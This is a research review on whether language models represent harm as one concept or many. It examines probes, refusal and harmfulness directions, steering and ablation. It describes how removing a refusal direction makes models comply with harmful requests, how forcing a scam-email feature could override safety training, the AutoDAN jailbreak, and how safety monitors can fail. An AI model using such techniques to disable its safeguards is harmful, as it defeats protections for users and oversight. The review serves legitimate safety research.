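# Is harmfulness one concept or many inside language models?

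## The question and the methods used to answer it

Large language models learn from text that includes fraud, abuse and weapons manuals. Before release, developers usually train them further to refuse requests for help with causing harm. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have looked for representations of harm inside these models, and they disagree about how many they have found. A model might have one representation that covers fraud, bombs and slurs and also drives refusal, or it might have several separate ones that happen to lead to similar answers. If there is only one, safety training on some harms should carry over to others, and an attack that disables that representation should disable all of the protection at once.

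Suppose a user asks a model for an email that poses as a bank's fraud department and gets the reader to type in a password. The model could label the request as harmful when asked to, decline it, explain how phishing emails work and whom they hurt, or write the email. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats these as four capabilities (detecting, refusing, explaining and generating) and finds that a model can lose the last while largely keeping the other three. A model that declines to write the email may still be able to write it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) identifies an internal feature for scam emails in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Forcing that feature to a high value could make the model produce a scam email that its safety training would ordinarily have blocked.

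"Does the model know that phishing is harmful?" is several questions. In this report, words like "know", "judge" and "recognise" are shorthand for things an experimenter can measure, such as a correct answer to a question about harm or a readable pattern in the model's activations.

### Harm, danger, toxicity, policy violation and refusal

Safety engineers define harm narrowly, as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, according to the international standard reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Harm*. Work on language models uses a wider definition. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for moderating chatbot conversations, sorts harmful requests into privacy violations, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses, with 13 subcategories. As a working definition, harm here means damage to someone, and a request is harmful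 if a compliant answer would cause or assist such damage.

Something is dangerous if it could cause harm. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013) defines the engineering term "hazard" as a potential source of harm. Chlorine gas is hazardous, but a textbook or swimming-pool manual that describes it doesn't hurt anyone.

Toxicity concerns wording and its effect on a conversation. A toxic comment is usually defined, following Perspective API's *How it Works*, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make someone leave a discussion. A policy violation is a request or answer that breaks the developer's written rules, which differ between companies and change over time.

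Refusal differs from the other four because it is something the model does. It also has causes unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) collects refusals of, among other things, requests for unqualified professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer.

The table below applies the five notions to some invented requests. In these examples, the assistant's developer bars personal investment advice, and training has made the assistant overly cautious about violent-sounding words.

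| Request | Harmful | Dangerous subject | Toxic | Against policy | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the spelling in "Only an idiot puts pineappel on pizza" | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Would you kindly explain how to build a pipe bomb? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Which cleaning products must I never mix? | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Should my savings go into bonds or an index fund? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
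| How do I kill a Python process? | no | no | no | no | yes |

Each pair of notions differs in at least one row. The bottom row is a real test item, which Rao and colleagues use to explain why a moderation tool must label refusal separately from harm. A reply that lectures the user about violence and a reply that gives the right command are both harmless, but only the lecture is a refusal.

Datasets still mix these concepts. *WildGuard* has "harmful language" as one of its four top-level categories, so much toxicity counts as harm by definition. People also disagree more about harm than about refusal. Three annotators labelled each item in the *WildGuard* test set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 for whether a reply was a refusal, 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether a reply was harmful. Any internal "harm signal" that researchers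 extract with labels like these is therefore based on a somewhat unclear notion of harm.

### Reading activations

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer it computes an activation for each token: a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running activation known as the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it:

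next x = x + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token's activation separately. Every part of the network adds its output to the same stream, so two different parts can add the same signal.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. The working assumption is that a direction in this space can stand for a concept, but this does not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

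The commonest way to get a direction is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it to find one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtracted:

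r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The subtraction keeps whatever differs on average between the two sets. Harmful prompts differ from ordinary requests in what they ask for, but the model is also about to refuse them, and people often phrase them differently. r can reflect all three differences. The literature's terminology also blurs harmfulness and refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) introduces this calculation as a way of extracting refusal directions, then in the next passage calls its result a "harmfulness direction". Separating the two requires prompts that are harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

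Cosine similarity measures how far two directions a and b point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones and −1 for opposites. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are nearly orthogonal, as Lee and colleagues note, so unrelated vectors typically give a value near 0, and 0.5 is a lot of overlap. Researchers often subtract the same pool of harmless prompts from every harm category, as Joad and colleagues did for most of theirs. This keeps the comparison between categories fair, but any quirk of the harmless pool then affects all the directions in the same way and makes them look more similar than they are.

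A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while leaving the model alone. The linear kind computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w are themselves a direction, the one along which the probe finds harmful and harmless prompts easiest to separate. Whether it has found harm is another matter. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, took harmful prompts and swapped the harmful content for something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged most of the innocent versions as malicious. What the probes had picked up was largely phrasing.

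### Changing activations

Reading shows what information is present. To find out what it does, researchers change it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, x' = x + αr, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the direction. If r has length 1, then x·r is the amount of r in x, and taking that amount away leaves none:

x' = x − (x·r)r

In two dimensions, with x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the product x·r is 3. Subtracting 3r from x gives (0, 4), which removes the component along r and leaves the rest unchanged. Arditi and colleagues steer at one layer but ablate at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back to the residual stream.

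If steering along r makes a model refuse a harmless request, r is enough to cause refusal in that setting. If ablating r stops the model from refusing harmful requests, refusal depended on r. Neither result establishes what r means. Arditi and colleagues give every reply a refusal score based on whether it contains stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish can count as a non-refusal. They also give each reply a separate safety score, using a second model to check for harmful content.

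Directions of this kind depend on the researcher's choice of prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f measures how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. The training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total amount of feature activity, so most of the f values are zero on any given token. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active, describe the feature, and steer or ablate it like any other direction. The largest of the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.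 The dictionary can therefore miss a good deal, so failing to find a feature for some kind of harm is weak evidence that the model has none.

All these methods work on activations, so they don't show which weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training, are responsible for a behavior. Pruning tests this by setting chosen weights to zero and checking which abilities get worse.

### Three senses of "one concept"

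With the methods in view, the claim that harmfulness is "one concept" splits into three.

- **One readable signal.** A single direction or probe separates harmful from harmless requests for every kind of harm, including kinds that played no part in finding it.
- **One causal signal.** Adding or removing a single direction changes the model's behaviour for every kind of harm.
- **The same weights.** The behaviour depends on the same parameters whichever kind of harm is involved.

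People slide between these, and they shouldn't, because each can be true without the others.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and point out that a probe can only show the first. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a mean accuracy of 0.90 on held-out data. They then ablated all 55 directions at five layers. The share of safe replies to a set of harmful prompts barely changed, going from 0.89 to 0.91. If anything, the model became slightly safer, whereas removing a signal that kept it safe should have made it less so. The result isn't decisive, because the ablation had not taken out all the information about harm. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new one also did well.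 Still, high probe accuracy did not predict a large effect on behaviour.

The reverse is just as possible. A model could have separate detectors for malware, hate speech and weapons, with no common representation of harm, that all feed a single "decline" signal late in the network. Steering that signal would switch refusal on or off for all three, and an experimenter might conclude that the model has a unified concept of harm when it only has a shared mechanism for refusing. Joad and colleagues' results raise a similar concern, because they found that steering along 11 different refusal directions has much the same effect on how often a model refuses, even though the directions differ.

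A single readable harm direction doesn't imply shared weights. The residual stream is a sum, so one set of weights could write the harm signal for malware and another could write the identical signal for hate speech. Nor do shared weights imply a shared signal, since a single weight matrix can write many directions. Orgad and colleagues also note that the weights they identify by pruning are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because the model collapses when all its other weights are set to zero. Several kinds of harmful answer might therefore depend on one common component, such as whatever lets the model go along with a forbidden request, and still differ in most of the machinery that produces them.

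Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only once it names a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. Their example is a small network that other researchers trained on the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The first result had looked like evidence against a linear representation, but the researchers had tested for the wrong feature. Tests for "harmful" could fail in the same way if a model sorts requests by a related property, such as whether a developer would object.

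### Shared and separate parts

"One or many" is also a false choice, for a reason that the geometry makes plain. Call a direction computed from one kind of harm, say fraud, a category direction c, and one computed from all kinds pooled together the general harm direction g. With both at length 1, c splits exactly into two parts:

c = (c·g)g + residual

The first part is what fraud has in common with harm in general, and the second, the category residual, is what is left. If the cosine similarity between c and g is 0.8, the residual has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Researchers who measure the same vector could therefore call harm one concept because of the 0.8 or many because of the 0.6. It is more useful to ask how much the kinds of harm share, at which stage of the computation, and with what effect on behaviour.

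Stage matters because a model may represent fraud and weapons separately when processing the request, together when producing a refusal, and separately again when wording the reply. Correct measurements at different layers or tokens would then disagree. Effect matters because a residual's length does not measure its influence on the output, so a short residual may determine whether the model answers while a long one encodes only the topic. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that even orthogonal directions are not guaranteed to be independent under intervention, because later layers are non-linear and can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other. Showing that two kinds of harm are causally separate therefore requires an experiment that changes one and checks that the other does not change.

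## What probes show about different kinds of harm

Probes let researchers compare kinds of harm with little compute. A researcher trains one probe for fraud, another for weapons and another for hate speech, then checks how closely their weights point in the same direction. Shah and colleagues did this for 55 kinds of harm and found that the probes were nearly identical. Some of this agreement, perhaps most of it, could come from the choice of prompts, so the result may be weaker evidence for a single concept than it seems.

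### Fifty-five nearly parallel probes

The 55 kinds come from CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories with five subcategories each, including racial hate, employment scams and ransomware. Shah and colleagues took ten questions from each subcategory as harmful examples. Their harmless examples were ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They trained a probe for each subcategory at each layer, using the activations of every token, and kept 10% of the data for testing. They mostly used the output of attention rather than the residual stream because it gave slightly better results. Every probe's test accuracy was above 0.84, and accuracy hardly depended on the kind of harm.

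Twenty prompts per probe is very few, though. If the researchers split their data by prompt, each test set had only two prompts. If they split it by token, tokens from the same prompt could land in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the accuracy.

To measure how many directions the probes spanned, they stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. This yields a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, or "energy". Each direction has a singular value s, and its share of the energy is s² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The effective rank K is the smallest number of directions that together reach a chosen share τ:

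K = min { m : (s₁² + … + sₘ²) / (s₁² + … + s₅₅²) ≥ τ }

With τ = 0.95, the 55 probes had an effective rank of 1 at every layer except the second-to-last, whereas 55 perpendicular vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 53. One direction also dominated in a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, though with a smaller share of the energy.

Effective rank measures how similar the probes are, not how many directions in the model carry information about harm. There are clearly several such directions, because when Shah and colleagues removed each original direction and trained new probes, the new probes had a mean accuracy of about 0.87, nearly as high as the first set. The new probes also resembled one another, with a single direction holding at least 84% of their energy at every layer.

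Shah and colleagues suggest that the subcategories may have a non-linear structure. A simpler explanation is that a probe's weights rarely point exactly along the difference between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one. Removing the direction of those weights therefore leaves part of the difference in place, and a second linear probe can use it.

The meaning of the dominant direction is also unclear. Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one detector by taking the highest score, and tested it on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Mean accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the earliest and latest layers, the detector tended to classify harmful requests as safe, even though taking the highest of 55 scores should bias it towards flagging inputs as harmful.

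The probes also give high scores to words with no obvious link to harm. Shah and colleagues ranked the words in 300 prompts from a toxicity dataset by probe score. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". On some other texts, the weapons probe did respond to "weapons", "chemical" and "attack". It also gave "weapons" a score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives.

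If the small differences between probes reflected meaning, the probes for phishing and identity theft should be closer to each other than to the probe for religious hatred. Shah and colleagues clustered the probes' weight vectors and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The index averaged roughly 0.0003 across layers and peaked at 0.072. With ten harmful prompts per probe, the differences may be mostly noise.

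CatQA's topics give another reason for doubt. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists lobbying, tax planning and retirement planning among them. Requests on these topics can be harmful, and one of the paper's examples asks for a plan to put a person's whole savings into one meme stock. But a direction shared by weapon making and retirement planning may reflect how CatQA questions differ from Alpaca prompts more than it reflects danger to anyone.

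Shah and colleagues subtracted the dominant direction at five layers, which raised the share of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts from 0.89 to 1.00 and slightly reduced general knowledge. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that refines a jailbreak over many rounds, from 0.94 to 0.5 in Llama, but in Qwen the attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

This doesn't show that the direction represents harm. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of each direction, so subtracting this one could move activations away from the harmful side or towards it, where the model might refuse more. Shah and colleagues also found that removing the dominant direction entirely changed safety as little as removing all 55.

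### How a shared baseline makes concepts look alike

All 55 probes had to separate CatQA questions from Alpaca prompts, so they could all rely on any incidental differences between the two sources.

Suppose each category direction is the sum of a shared part with squared length 9 and a part of its own with squared length 1 that is orthogonal to everything else. Each direction then has squared length 10. The dot product of any two is 9, because only their shared parts overlap, so their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. The total energy of 55 such directions, meaning the sum of their squared lengths, is 550. The shared direction accounts for 9 from each, or 495. The top component is tilted slightly from the shared direction towards the average of the separate parts, which raises this to 496, or about 90% of the total.

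Now suppose that 8 of the 9 came only from differences in style between the harmful and harmless datasets. Prompts that matched in style would remove those 8 and leave a shared part of 1:

| | Unmatched prompts | Matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of shared part | 9 | 1 |
| Squared length of separate part | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity between two categories | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Energy in the top component | about 90% | about 51% |
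| Effective rank at τ = 0.95 | 28 | 50 |

The model is the same in both columns, and so is its representation of harm. Only the harmless prompts have changed.

The table also shows how sensitive effective rank is to the threshold. For 55 vectors of equal length with the same cosine similarity ρ between every pair, the top component's share is (1 + 54ρ)/55. To reach an effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.95, ρ has to be about 0.95. Shah and colleagues' probes must therefore have been even more alike than those in the left-hand column. Their result can't show how much of that similarity came from harm and how much from the datasets.

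*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compares ways of building vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in four language models. When every vector is a difference from one common baseline, the mean cosine similarity between concepts is 0.68–0.84, and even unrelated concepts get nearly parallel vectors. Subtracting the average over all the concepts brings the mean similarity to 0.00.

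That correction gives 0.00 by construction, because it removes everything the concepts have in common. If fraud, weapons and hate speech do share a representation of harmfulness, subtracting the average over harms would delete it along with the dataset's quirks. Matched prompts are better because they keep the difference in harm and remove as much else as possible. Park and colleagues, for example, pair a request to plan a hidden indoor operation for growing illegal cannabis with one for growing heirloom tomatoes, and compute their category residuals from such pairs.

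A shared harmless baseline can make many concepts look like one. High cosine similarity or low effective rank is therefore weak evidence of a single concept unless it was computed with matched prompts. This doesn't mean that harm has 55 separate representations.

### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues tested how much probes rely on style, using seven sets of harmful prompts, four sets of harmless ones, and chat models from three families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Their probes read the last token at the last layer. When the training and test prompts came from the same sources, accuracy was over 98%.

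Probes trained to detect harmful prompts can do much worse on prompts from new sources. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval and harmless ones from Alpaca, scored 99.5% on held-out prompts from those sets but caught only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. Probes for larger models did no better. When the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench, while random guessing would have caught half.

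In the first of three further checks, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, without using a model's activations. Its accuracy on prompts from familiar sources was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require a representation of harm or even a language model.

They then tested the probes on the "cleaned" prompts, which are harmless because they replace, for example, a bomb with bread. The probes had correctly labelled at least 98.6% of the original prompts, but they labelled only 8% to 37% of the cleaned ones as harmless, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts so that they no longer resembled the originals in form, the share labelled harmless rose to between 83% and 100%. They conclude that the probes had learned "instructional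 patterns", the typical form of a harmful request.

The improvement after rephrasing is weaker evidence than it looks. The earlier tests showed that these probes tend to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless even when they are harmful. Rephrasing made the cleaned prompts less familiar, so this tendency could explain some of the improvement.

The last check used harmless questions that contain alarming words, taken from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The probes flagged 40–80% of these questions as harmful, so they evidently respond to trigger words as well as phrasing.

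These experiments are convincing about the probes Wang and colleagues trained, but less informative about the models. Harmful content and harmful-sounding phrasing always came together in the training data, so nothing penalised a probe for using phrasing. A probe trained this way will use whatever separates the two sets most easily, even if a cleaner signal for harm is also available.

Some evidence suggests that a cleaner signal exists. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5–100% of each dataset. The test sets were the original AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly (another collection of ordinary instructions), so trigger words could have helped here too. But the probes went wrong by learning the quirks of each source from labelled examples, and the models had no such examples.

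### Tests with matched wording

A fairer test trains the probe on harmful and harmless prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using all of XSTest, which includes both harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and harmful ones, such as how to kill a person. The results are in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

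Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that it had not seen in training. In four base models, meaning models before chat training, the probes scored 0.88–0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.73. So the activations contained something beyond the words, and it generalized to new types of prompt. This is better evidence for a common readable signal than a low effective rank is, but it is only partial evidence, because XSTest sorts its prompts mostly by why they are confusing, such as homonyms and figures of speech. Only a few types, such as discrimination and privacy, correspond to kinds of harm.

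The advantage shrank when Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, a different over-refusal benchmark. The probes' AUC was 0.67–0.84, against 0.64 for the text-only classifier. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They were still responding in part to the appearance of harm, which is a problem for using them as monitors.

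Chat models show a similar pattern. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight of them, using harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. At the last token of the request, the probes' AUC was at least 0.998. They did as well on 202 pairs of requests with identical word counts, so length doesn't explain the result. On sources not used in training, AUC fell to 0.83–0.96 when the harmless requests were ordinary ones and to 0.67–0.93 when they were the hard, harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the original score to the sources of the prompts.

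*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a more favourable result with a method that compares the signs of the entries in an activation. The method needs no training on labelled prompts, so it is less likely to pick up a dataset's quirks. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with charged wording, such as a request to kill a runaway process, with an AUC of 0.86–0.95 in seven of eight models and 0.79 in the eighth.

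These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of "False Sense of Security". Models carry information about harm beyond vocabulary, and a linear readout can recover some of it. But the readout's margin over a plain-text baseline ranges from large to almost nothing depending on the benchmark, so a single accuracy figure is weak evidence of how good the readout is.

### Seven kinds of harm over the course of training

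Examining an untrained model is another way to find out where the structure comes from. Its weights are random and it has no concept of harm, so any pattern that harm categories form in its activations must come from the prompts and the way the network encodes tokens.

Maruyama and Pace followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training), from initialisation to the finished chat model. They used seven categories of harmful prompt from the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had up to 1,000 training prompts, compared with the ten that Shah and colleagues used. At layer 15, they computed a difference in means between each category's prompts and Alpaca prompts, and a general harm direction from all seven categories combined.

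The seven directions never merged, even in the finished model. Those for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination were further out, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply in the first thousand steps or so and then stayed broadly stable. The main exception was during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of chat training, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm.

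Much of this apparent pattern of shared harm with persistent separate parts was already there at initialisation, including the cluster and privacy's distance from it. A network with random weights can't have learned that privacy violations differ from violence, so the distance is probably there because prompts about privacy use different words or sentence forms. The common Alpaca baseline could explain some of the similarity between categories, as in the worked example, and the wording of each category could explain some of the differences.

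The accuracy results support the same conclusion. At initialisation, the directions separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 or more. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early AUCs dropped to roughly 0.6–0.8. Against the cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues, the untrained network scored about 0.5–0.7 and later checkpoints scored higher, so training did improve the separation.

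Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels 20 times gave an average AUC of 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual shuffles at late checkpoints could score well above or below that. In a highly organised activation space, even meaningless labels can correlate with some real difference between prompts.

Maruyama and Pace also separated the learned part from the inherited part by steering the finished chat model with directions from six checkpoints. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or, after rescaling, had no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards had modest effects of the expected sign, and those from after chat training had much larger ones. A similar arrangement of categories at the start and end of training therefore doesn't mean that the directions have the same effect.

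This work warrants more caution than the other studies here. Maruyama and Pace call it exploratory, and it covers only one model. It is also a forum post, so it has not had the scrutiny that a published paper would get. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited with a language model, but that is not evidence that the measurements are wrong.

Two stronger sources also probe an untrained model as a control, but on subjects other than harm. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that these probes score 0.86–0.89 on tasks involving numbers, apparently because they learn a value for each number token. High scores on untrained models are therefore a problem for probing in general, not just for probes of harm.

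The closer comparison is *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which studied moral judgements in OLMo-2 1B. The dataset had 200 pairs of sentences that differ in one or two mild words, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The pairs came in four types, which shared almost none of the words that differed within pairs. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth.

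Probe accuracy was 0.55 at initialisation, about chance. It rose to around 0.82 by step 9,000 and stayed there, while a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.60. Careful matching therefore removes the head start at initialisation, and the remaining accuracy comes from something the model learned early in training. The moral difference depends on the whole sentence, so a list of bad words can't explain the probe's accuracy.

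Reblitz-Richardson did not compare kinds of harm, so the result does not show whether the clusters in Olmo 3 would still appear under the same test. A follow-up experiment should combine the two approaches by using matched pairs for each harm category and measuring the geometry at initialisation and again after training. If privacy were still separate from the other categories in the trained model but not in the untrained one, that would be good evidence that the model learned the distinction.

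### Information that is present and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that some property can be read from a particular layer and token for the tested prompts. How confidently we can call that property harm depends on the controls: matched wording, a text-only classifier, prompts from unseen sources and an untrained copy of the model. By that standard, there is fair evidence that models carry a readable signal related to harm, and that it extends to at least some prompts unlike those used to find it. There is weaker evidence about how separate the kinds of harm are, because the two detailed comparisons, one with 55 categories and one with seven, both used a baseline of harmless prompts that were not matched to the harmful ones.

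A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information might sit in another layer or at another token, or have a form that a linear probe can't read. The training prompts might also have contained a shortcut that was easier to learn, as they did for Wang and colleagues.

Even a perfectly controlled probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Cao and colleagues trained probes on chat models, froze the probes, and applied them to copies of those models that had been trained further on harmless data. One copy of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, yet the frozen probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly at the last token of the request, with an AUC of at least 0.9987. The sources of the prompts probably inflate the AUC, but they can't explain why the probe's readout held steady while the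 model's behaviour changed so much.

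## Steering experiments on judging harm and refusing

The best-known steering and ablation experiments found a direction that controls refusal, and many readers assumed it was the model's representation of harm. Later work tried to separate the two by asking models a question that they would answer one way if they judged something harmful and the opposite way if they were refusing.

### One direction that controls refusal

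Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A chat model's template places a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the start of the reply. The researchers computed a difference in means at each of these tokens and at each layer, producing many candidate directions per model. They tested the candidates on a small set of held-out prompts and kept the best one. It had to stop refusals when ablated and cause them when added, and ablating it had to leave replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

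Ablating the chosen direction stopped the models from refusing most of the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. Adding the direction made them refuse most of 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. One steered Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga and called the request dangerous.

Removing the direction doesn't always work so well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats the ablation and reports that refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at zero.

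The method used to find the refusal direction doesn't show that it represents harm, even though replies like the one about yoga suggest that it does. The difference in means mixes harm with refusal. The selection step then favours refusal, because candidates are scored by their effect on refusing and not by whether they change how harmful the model judges the request to be. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often treat the direction as harm anyway, and that some use an activation's similarity to it to predict whether a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allowed that it might represent harm, danger or nothing that people have a word for. Wollschläger and colleagues later identified several such directions that work independently of one another.

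### Two tokens and four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues first found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the user's request. These tokens come after the request ends, so they add no information about what the user wants. If refusal depends on them, the model may compute whether to refuse at those tokens, after it has processed the request.

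The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. For "How do I make a bomb?", the first is the question mark. In a Llama 2 prompt, the second is part of the marker that closes the user's turn.

They sorted plain requests, without any jailbreak wording, into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, and harmless and accepted. The groups where the model behaved as intended served as reference clusters, and the groups where it made a mistake were the test. For an activation a, a score of the following kind shows which reference cluster is nearer:

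s = cos(a, mean of refused harmful) − cos(a, mean of accepted harmless)

A positive score groups a request with the harmful requests that the model refused. Harmful requests that the model accepted should score high at a token if activations there reflect harm, and low if they reflect refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that the two tokens give opposite results:

| Test group | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last prompt token |
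|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

So activations group by harm at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only position where both test groups fell on the side matching their harmfulness in every model.

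This suggests that the models judged these requests correctly and still gave the wrong kind of reply. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the last prompt token might also encode harm, and encode it wrongly. A model that had come to judge a harmful request as harmless would accept it. Clustering can't distinguish this mistaken judgement from a decision to comply, since either would put the request in the harmless cluster.

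The model may also represent the accepted requests as less harmful to begin with. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) softened the wording of harmful requests without changing their intent. Gemma-4-31B switched from refusing to answering 344 of them, and these scored 3.8 standard deviations lower on a harmfulness direction after the rewording. This is compatible with the clusters, because a request can be nearer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one and still give a weaker harm signal than the requests the model refuses. But "the model knew it was harmful and complied anyway" is too simple a description of some failures.

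### The reply inversion task

To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the last instruction token. They took the refusal direction from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models refuse them. The two directions therefore have the same visible effect on ordinary requests, and a low cosine similarity between them doesn't show that they represent different concepts.

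The reply inversion task separates judging harm from refusing by changing the answer the model must give when it judges a request harmful. The prompt states what a user wants to do, such as make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgment of harm, which normally leads to a refusal, therefore leads to "Certainly", a word that models often use when they are about to comply.

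Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a harmless and a harmful request:

| The user wants to make | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction reverses the answer both times. A change in how harmful the model judges the request to be explains this, and it also explains why adding the direction to an ordinary harmless request made the model refuse. It is hard to explain both results as an effect on word choice alone. If the direction only promoted refusing words, the model would have kept answering "No" about the cake. If it only promoted agreeable words such as "Certainly", the model would have become more willing to help with the ordinary request.

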